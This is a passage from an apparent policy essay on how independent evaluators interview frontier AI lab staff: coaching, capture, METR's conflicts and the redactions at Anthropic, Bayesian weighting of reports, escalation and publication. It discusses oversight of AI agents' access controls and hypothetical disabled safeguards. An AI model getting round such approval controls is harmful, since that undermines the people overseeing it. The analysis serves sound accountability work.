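| A whole team's account changes between rounds | Ask what changed and when, then check the records | The company fixed the problem |

Some experimental evidence supports asking about unexpected details. In *Outsmarting the Liars* (2009), Vrij, Leal and colleagues questioned pairs of people separately about a lunch they said they had eaten together. Some pairs had eaten together and others had only prepared a story. The liars' answers matched well on the opening questions, which they had expected, but less well when the interviewer asked about the restaurant's layout or asked for a drawing. By comparing the answers within each pair, the researchers could classify up to 80% of people correctly.

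That accuracy is too low to single out individuals. Suppose the company has coached six of 60 respondents, and a test is right 80% of the time for both coached and uncoached people. It would flag about five of the coached respondents and about 11 of the others, so more than two thirds of the flags would be wrong. Lab staff may also be repeating a true answer that someone helped them phrase, which is quite different from inventing a lunch.

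A better test compares answers across the whole group. The interviewing body could choose 60 respondents, give the company half of the names a week ahead, and announce the rest on the morning of the interviews. If 30% of the surprise group but only 10% of the early group mentioned dropping a safety test, coaching would be a likely explanation. With 30 people in each half, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 20, but the same gap over four rounds would be very unlikely to. This method can't detect coaching if the company coaches everyone all the time, so the interviewing body should use it alongside the tablet question about whether anyone has told the respondent what to say.

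### Supervisors who came round to the banks' view

Influence over interviewers is harder to see because it may involve no instructions. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) defines regulatory capture as industry influence that leads to a policy against the public interest. The paper describes several routes to capture. A company can offer officials incentives, such as a future job, or control what they know. Officials may also share an industry's assumptions because they have similar backgrounds, belong to the same social networks or admire its people. In seven of the paper's 17 interviews with AI policy experts, the expert mentioned influence through status. Wei and colleagues stress that industry influence isn't always capture, since regulators need companies' expertise.

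In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked the finance professor David Beim to investigate why the bank's supervisors had missed the dangers before the financial crisis. Beim's team interviewed the supervisors in confidence. The supervisors said that seeking consensus diluted findings and that people were afraid to contradict their bosses. Some were reluctant to confront banks because they depended on those banks for information. One said of an early posting at a bank, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up.

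The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra as a specialist after the crisis and assigned her to Goldman Sachs in 2011. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in 2014. In one, Fed supervisors discuss a deal that her team's leader had called "legal but shady", in which a Spanish bank paid Goldman to hold some shares temporarily. The supervisors questioned Goldman about it politely. Afterwards, one of them worried that pressing too hard might discourage Goldman from telling the Fed about such deals in future.

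Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change this finding and that the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012 because she refused. The New York Fed rejected her allegations about its supervision and said it had dismissed her entirely because of her performance. A judge threw out her lawsuit in 2014 because the law she relied on didn't cover her complaint, so the court never decided who was right about Goldman.

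The recordings cover one team at one bank, and they don't prove that anyone broke a rule or wanted a favour. But the supervisor's worry was reasonable, because a supervisor who depends on voluntary disclosure risks being told less after being harsh. The New York Fed at least had legal powers it could use if Goldman stopped talking.

### Whether the hope of a job makes inspectors softer

Several studies have found that people go easy on a future employer:

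- Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied credit analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. The analysts had given those companies inflated ratings before they moved, judging by what other agencies said about the same companies.
- In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other firms that might have.

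Other studies have found roughly the opposite. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 accounting cases. Those who later joined law firms that defend companies against the SEC had generally been tougher while at the SEC, apparently to show off their skill, though the pattern was weaker in some groups. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found that more people moved between bank regulators and the industry when enforcement was strict. Banks hiring regulators for their knowledge of the rules would explain this better than banks returning favours.

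How the hope of a job affects people's work may depend largely on what the future employer wants. A law firm wants a lawyer who wins, while a company issuing bonds would like a high rating. AI labs pay for the skill of breaking safeguards, but they may place less value on the skill of getting an engineer to admit to skipping a test. Evaluators who hope to work at a lab could therefore try harder in technical tests and be gentler in interviews.

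### Taking the choice of auditor away from the company

The strongest evidence on independence comes from a two-year trial in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The state already required polluting plants to have private auditors measure their emissions. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so auditors who wanted to be rehired had good reason to please the plant.

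The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Plants in the control group carried on as before. In the other group:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants to repeat the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

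Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

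Some auditors worked under both systems at once. They reported more honestly at the plants that hadn't chosen them, so better auditors alone don't explain the difference. But the trial introduced the changes together, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements.

Those measurements are also the hardest part to replicate with interviews. An engineer can return to a chimney and measure the same thing again, but a respondent may give a different answer the second time for reasons unrelated to the interviewer.

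### METR at Anthropic

METR has published more about its own conflicts of interest during staff interviews at a frontier lab than any other evaluator, which makes it the best case to examine and the easiest to criticise. The strongest part of Gyges's September 2026 criticism concerns METR's disclosed social ties to lab staff. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials also considered existing evaluators too close to the companies.

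Some of these ties are close. Curi noted that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR.

The argument about money is weaker. METR takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations made or directed by frontier lab employees. Its *Updates* list about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. Gyges traced $10 million of earlier funding through the RAND Corporation to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but conceded there was no proof that anyone had meant the money for METR. METR's public summary of its donation rule mentions the companies' employees but not their investors. The free tokens METR gets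 for using AI models are a more direct benefit, and Gyges thinks they may be worth millions of dollars.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic involved a conflict of interest, because one member of METR's team had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bot Mutiny reports that this person received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without the conflict reviewed the person's work. Such a review is a reasonable safeguard for a calculation, which the reviewer can repeat. It would work less well for an interview, because the notes don't show which follow-up questions an interviewer hoping for a job chose not to ask.

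In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) uses the case to criticise AEF-1, an independence standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. The standard's checklist includes a question about whether evaluators work for the company "simultaneously", so METR could correctly answer no. The question also doesn't cover people who have just left a company. One contributor to METR's Frontier Risk Report had previously worked at OpenAI, which the report covered. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks about competing interests from the previous 48 months. METR disclosed the job talks even though the checklist question didn't require it.

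Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. METR hadn't reached a conclusion, so nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding a bad result, but outsiders can't rule it out. As Brinsa describes it, METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could decline individual requests. A company with that power can avoid an unfavorable finding by withdrawing the question, without influencing how the assessor answers it.

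METR's most serious problem may be that it depends on the companies for access. It acknowledged that criticising Anthropic's redactions might affect its access to companies. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR had let the four companies leave the process at any point without the public finding out, partly to maintain its relationships with them. It also set a fairly high threshold for contesting redactions. Segarra's colleague had a similar worry at Goldman, except that METR has no legal powers.

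METR has nonetheless criticised Anthropic in public several times. In May, METR (2026) said that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November it publicly complained about the redactions and said that Anthropic's models might already have crossed a warning threshold. An evaluator fully under Anthropic's influence wouldn't have published these criticisms. Still, METR agreed with Anthropic each time that the risk was low, and readers can't know which criticisms it decided not to make.

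Anthropic's terms have also improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the review, though it removed nothing. Under the October terms, METR publishes its own results. Anthropic rules out equity and financial dependence for evaluators, and says they shouldn't depend on it operationally either. It is also talking to other organisations, including Hugging Face. Having more evaluators would make it easier to compare them, but also easier for Anthropic, which would choose them, to replace any one of them.

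### Independence and expertise

Barring anyone with ties to a frontier lab would be the easiest way to avoid these conflicts, but it would exclude many of the people who understand the work. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that former lab staff are well placed to evaluate models. The companies and officials have an interest in saying this, but it is probably true.

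Bak-Coleman explains that American cardiology associations let guideline panel members with ties to a relevant company join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. A similar rule for interviews would preserve some of this expertise. A former Anthropic researcher could teach interviewers how the company's systems work and suggest questions, while others interview the staff and judge their answers.

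Pooled funding and random assignment deserve the most effort because they have the best evidence. Frontier labs could pay into a fund according to their revenue, and a board independent of them could assign the evaluators. The fund could also buy tokens at the normal price. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) instead has companies generally pay the evaluator a fair market rate that never depends on the results. But the auditors in Gujarat gave false readings without needing a bonus for them, because a plant could choose someone else the next year. Apollo Research also bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, and a pool should copy that rule.

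Random assignment requires several qualified evaluators for each risk, and there may not yet be enough. An evaluator of one lab can also have ties to another. Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an embedded assessor in November, had received an investment from Anthropic in 2025. A lab should be able to reject an assigned evaluator for a proven conflict of interest or security problem, but not because it dislikes the evaluator's last report.

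Rotating interviewers is cheap, but the team loses some of its knowledge of the lab each time people leave. In a team of six, replacing two people every four months would give each person a year at the lab and keep four who already know it at each change. Those who leave could join the team interviewing at another company, though the first company would worry about its secrets going with them. Staff would also have to get used to new interviewers, and some would lose the one they had come to trust.

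A cooling-off period would deal with job offers more directly. Federal law makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving their agency before working for a bank they recently supervised. METR probably couldn't impose the same rule by contract, because California law voids most agreements not to work for a particular employer. A long ban might also put off good researchers, who already give up a great deal of pay to work for a nonprofit. Until a legislature creates a short ban for evaluators, the interviewing body can require its staff to report their first conversation with a company about a job and to stop interviewing that company's employees the same day.

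Repeat interviews would lose the least expertise. A separate organisation could re-interview a random 24 of the 240 people seen in a year. If one respondent in five would tell the new interviewers about a problem that the regular team hadn't heard about, the chance that none of the 24 would mention it is less than 1%. But people sometimes say more just because they are asked twice, so the regular team should also repeat some of its own interviews to show how much of the difference comes from who is asking.

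## From answers to findings, warnings and public reports

Even a frank answer to an independent interviewer is only one person's account. Suppose a company requires a manager to approve any extra access before an AI agent gets it. In a June interview, an engineer says that her team gives agents the access straight away and collects the approvals on Fridays. If she is right, the approval requirement isn't working in practice. The interviewing body has to check her account without letting her manager learn that it came from her.

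### Recording and coding the answer

The note-taker stays close to the interviewee's own wording and keeps any interpretation separate. The note also records whether the interviewee did this herself, saw it or only heard about it, and when it last happened. She mentions that no other team waits until Friday, so that detail could identify her team and should never leave the file.

The company shouldn't see the file either. Charnock and colleagues list limits on offsite copies and rules for reviewing evaluators' notes as possible terms of an embedded assessment. Such terms can protect training secrets, but a company that reviewed interview notes would learn what its staff had said, so the contract should exempt those notes.

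Coding means giving each answer labels from a fixed list, so that the interviewing body can count similar answers. The engineer's answer might get "agent permissions" for its subject, "workaround" for its type and "took part" for its basis. Two people should code the answers separately, because the labels depend on judgment. Suppose each person labels 10 of 60 answers as workarounds, and they agree on 54. That is 90% agreement, but chance alone would produce about 72%, since most answers aren't workarounds. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is (0.90 − 0.72)/(1 − 0.72), or about 0.64. The two coders agreed on only seven workarounds, so they need a clearer definition before anyone compares the count with last quarter's.

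### How much a few reports are worth

Suppose ten respondents work with AI agents and would know if approvals came late. Before the interviews, the interviewing body puts the chance that the control fails in practice at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If the control fails, each respondent has a 30% chance of reporting it. If it works, each has a 5% chance of reporting a failure anyway, perhaps because of a misunderstanding.

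By Bayes' rule, each report multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.05, or 6. Each person who reports nothing multiplies them by 0.7/0.95, or about 0.74. With two reports and eight people who say nothing, the odds become:

(1/9) × 6² × (0.7/0.95)⁸ ≈ 0.35

That is a chance of about 26%, and a third report raises it to about 74%. The next table also gives results for a workplace with more false reports and for one where staff are less candid.

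| Reports from ten people | Original assumptions | False reports twice as common (0.10) | Less candid staff (0.10 instead of 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 1% | 6% |
| 1 | 4% | 3% | 12% |
| 2 | 26% | 12% | 22% |
| 3 | 74% | 34% | 38% |
| 4 | 96% | 67% | 56% |

Under the original assumptions, a single report makes a failure less likely than it seemed before the interviews, because a real failure would produce three reports on average. The interviewing body still shouldn't ignore the engineer, because the formula treats every report alike, and a detailed account from someone who took part deserves more weight than a vague suspicion. Nobody has measured these probabilities at an AI company, so the interviewing body should try several values and be wary of any conclusion that holds for only one of them.

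The calculation also assumes that the ten people answer independently. If three of them heard the story from the same colleague, they count as one source. With one report and seven people who said nothing, the chance is 7% instead of 74%. Once the interviewers know where the story came from, they could include the colleague's whole team in the next round to avoid asking for the colleague by name.

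### Checking the records without exposing her

The approval system should record when each agent got its access and when a manager approved it. The interviewing body should ask for every team's records for the whole quarter, to avoid pointing to the engineer's team. It would be better if the company sent the same records every quarter before the interviews begin, so that no request follows from anything a respondent said.

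Evaluators with employee-like access might be able to search the system themselves, but their searches can also leave a trail. Charnock and colleagues suggest logging evaluators' activity to detect misuse. Managers might see that log, so evaluators' searches should also cover every team. The paper says the company should give a specific reason if it refuses to provide the records. The interviewing body can note the refusal in its finding.

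Suppose the records have an 80% chance of containing a suspicious number of late approvals if the control fails, and a 10% chance if it works. Finding that pattern after two reports would raise the probability of a failure from 26% to 74%, the same increase as a third report would produce. Not finding it would lower the probability to 7%.

Some answers can't be checked against records, such as an engineer's statement that her manager dismissed a doubt about a release. The interviewing body could instead ask everyone in the next round the same question about dismissed doubts, or sit in on the next release meeting.

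### The company's reply and the grade

In this example, the interviewers find that 322 of 2,300 approvals, or 14%, came after the agent had access. They send the company that figure without mentioning any interview. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), recommends giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without undue influence over the conclusions. The company might show that 40 of the late approvals were emergencies covered by a separate rule. If it asks the interviewers to call the rest "minor", it is disputing the conclusion, and they can print its view alongside their own.

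Draft reports can lead to new evidence as well as complaints. Charnock and colleagues report that METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. After earlier versions of the report exposed some limitations, OpenAI agreed to two more visits, and the evaluators spent six days on site in total.

The interviewing body then grades its confidence in each finding. A simple scale might use "high" when records or a test confirm the problem, "moderate" when at least two people give first-hand accounts that don't share a source, and "low" for anything weaker. Someone who didn't hold the interviews should check the grade, since an interviewer may have come to like or distrust a respondent. The finding that approvals are late would get "high", and the engineer's account of why her team delays them would get "low" unless a colleague independently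 gave the same reason.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an entire audit can provide. At the lowest levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. Staff interviews can reduce an auditor's reliance on official answers, which is part of what the second level requires.

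The interviewers can now close a finding, make a recommendation or warn someone more senior. If the records had contained no late approvals and nobody else had reported any, they would have closed the matter but kept the note in case of similar reports later. Here they recommend that the software block access until a manager approves it. They check the fix before closing the finding, as bank examiners do. Charnock and colleagues want the company to publish which recommendations it will adopt and to report its progress. Brundage and colleagues add that a conclusion should expire when its assumptions stop being true, which could happen here as soon as the company replaces its approval system.

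### When reported concerns fall

An interviewing body that returns every quarter can track a few indicators. Useful ones might include the share of respondents who know of a recent workaround, the share who decided against raising a concern, the median forecast of how long a safeguard will last, and the time the company takes to fix a problem the body finds.

The number of reported concerns is the hardest to interpret, because it depends on both how common the problem is and how willing people are to mention it. If 40% of 60 respondents know of a late approval and half of them say so, the interviewers hear about it from 12 people. If that drops to six in the next round, the company may have halved the problem, respondents may have become half as willing to mention it, or the drop may be due to chance. With 60 people per round, the count would rise or fall by at least six about one time in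 five even if the problem and people's willingness to mention it stayed the same.

Other evidence can help separate the explanations.

| What else happens when reported concerns fall | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Late approvals in the records fall too | Better practice |
| Late approvals stay level, and more people skip questions or decline interviews | More fear |
| Late approvals stay level, but AI agents now handle most access requests | Fewer people see the problem |
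| Current staff report less, but people who have left report as much as before | More fear, or leavers describing old practices |

A company shouldn't reward managers for reducing the number of concerns, since the easiest way to do that is to discourage people from raising them. Rewarding managers for fixing problems promptly is safer, because the interviewers can check whether the fixes work.

### Whom to warn

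Charnock and colleagues describe taking serious findings to a senior employee responsible for safety, and recommend that the company make this person formally accountable for its response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to an independent oversight body, such as the board, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As embedded assessments mature, a government body would hear about particularly serious or unresolved concerns that the company's own governance had failed to address.

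That order works well for late approvals, but it is too slow for a danger that could kill people this week, and it fails if the complaint is about the senior safety employee. An interviewing body could agree on thresholds like these before the first interview.

| Situation | Who hears | When |
|---|---|---|
| A control probably fails, but no harm is imminent | Senior safety employee | End of the round |
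| The company has missed a deadline for a serious fix, or the finding concerns the senior safety employee | Board or other oversight body | Within a week |
| A credible account describes an imminent danger to life | Senior safety employee, board and government together | The same day |

The interviewers don't need to be sure before giving an urgent warning. If a false alarm does harm F and staying silent about a real danger does harm H, a warning is worthwhile when the chance of real danger exceeds F/(F + H). If silence would do 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 5%. The 26% chance from two reports would therefore justify an urgent call about a disabled biological-weapons safeguard, but for late approvals, where silence would do less harm, it would justify only checking the records.

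A warning can conflict with the promise of confidentiality. If only two people know that someone disabled the safeguard, telling the company could expose whichever of them spoke. The interviewer should first return to the respondent, as promised in the opening statement, to explain the risk and ask whether there is another way to confirm the danger. An evaluator with access to the system might test the safeguard directly, and the warning can then describe the test. If there is no time for that, the interviewers should still give the warning but include only what is needed to stop the harm.

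This exception has to stay narrow. If interviewers use it for a missed deadline or an embarrassing memo, staff will stop believing the promise of confidentiality. Even one unnecessary breach could lead them to keep quiet about more dangers than the breach exposed.

### Redaction at Anthropic in 2026

When Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access in October, it said evaluators would share evidence and reasoned conclusions about risk. It also said some information, such as details of computing power and training, had to stay private because it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic could require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

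According to METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, published three weeks later, Anthropic had the broader power to redact any non-public information, which includes almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company. Anthropic used this power to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR's work had begun in August, so it may have followed an older agreement than the one Anthropic announced.

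METR's right to disclose the redactions also let it say whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even that was difficult, because describing some redactions clearly would have revealed the redacted information.

Much of the missing evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether they would have interpreted it as METR did. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

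Earlier redactions had been easier to defend. METR (2025) reviewed both the full and redacted versions of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also drew on an unredacted copy and discussed what Anthropic had removed. In both cases, Anthropic was redacting its own report and METR could comment on the redactions, whereas in November Anthropic was redacting the evaluator's report. METR passed on Anthropic's reason but, according to Brinsa, didn't endorse it.

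On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. In a reply with the same title that day, Byrne (2026) argued that reasons for not publishing information don't justify withholding it from a committee that would receive it in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

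Byrne's argument is persuasive because Anthropic's stated worry is about competitors, and a committee can read a document without publishing it. Leaks are still possible, and Anthropic may fear setting a precedent for other parliaments. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, with a redacted version for the public and the full report for boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. For staff interviews, even the full report must leave out anything that could identify a source, because executives are among the people respondents may fear.

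### Evidence that could help a rival

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published in September, METR employee Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues for publishing more. Cotra thinks readers should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but shouldn't have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. Publishing the evidence would let outside scientists reach their own conclusions and make it easier to spot an incompetent or overly friendly evaluator. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable.

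She also observes that AI companies learn about each other's work mainly from what they publish. That is a reason to publish safety methods, since a rival could copy a better way of monitoring its agents, but it also supports Anthropic's worry where training methods are concerned. Most findings from an interview programme would concern safety practices, and knowing that 14% of approvals came late wouldn't help a rival train a model faster. A company might still want to hide that figure because it is embarrassing.

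Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the company couldn't remove a finding for being unfavourable. The evaluator would also tell readers whether any redaction was material to its conclusions. METR's companion review of Anthropic's August risk report came closer to this. Anthropic had the same broad right to redact, but METR could describe every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

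### What a report can safely publish

Under the GovAI proposal, the company sees each report before publication. The interviewing body must therefore remove anything that could identify a respondent before it sends the company a draft, because redacting it later would hide the respondent's identity from the public but not from their employer.

Direct quotations risk identifying the speaker even without a name. The remarks METR published from unnamed Anthropic staff, on subjects such as hiring, were unlikely to get anyone into trouble. But if an employee admits to bypassing a control and only a few people could have said it, even a paraphrase may reveal who it was.

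When no record can confirm a finding, the interviewing body can publish totals for large groups, with the exact question, the number of people who answered and the number who declined. It can also report disagreement among staff, as METR did on the causes of Anthropic's speedup. A serious claim from one person should stay out of the public report until the interviewers can confirm it another way.

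The late approvals are easier to publish, because the records support the finding without the engineer's account. The report might say: "Managers must approve extra access for AI agents in advance. Between April and June, 322 of 2,300 approvals came after the agent already had access. We have high confidence in this finding. The company will block access until a manager approves it, and we will check the records again in October." The passage doesn't mention Fridays or the engineer's team.

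If the company could redact any non-public information, it could still remove both numbers. The contract could prevent this by listing, before the first interview, the kinds of figures the company may correct but not delete.
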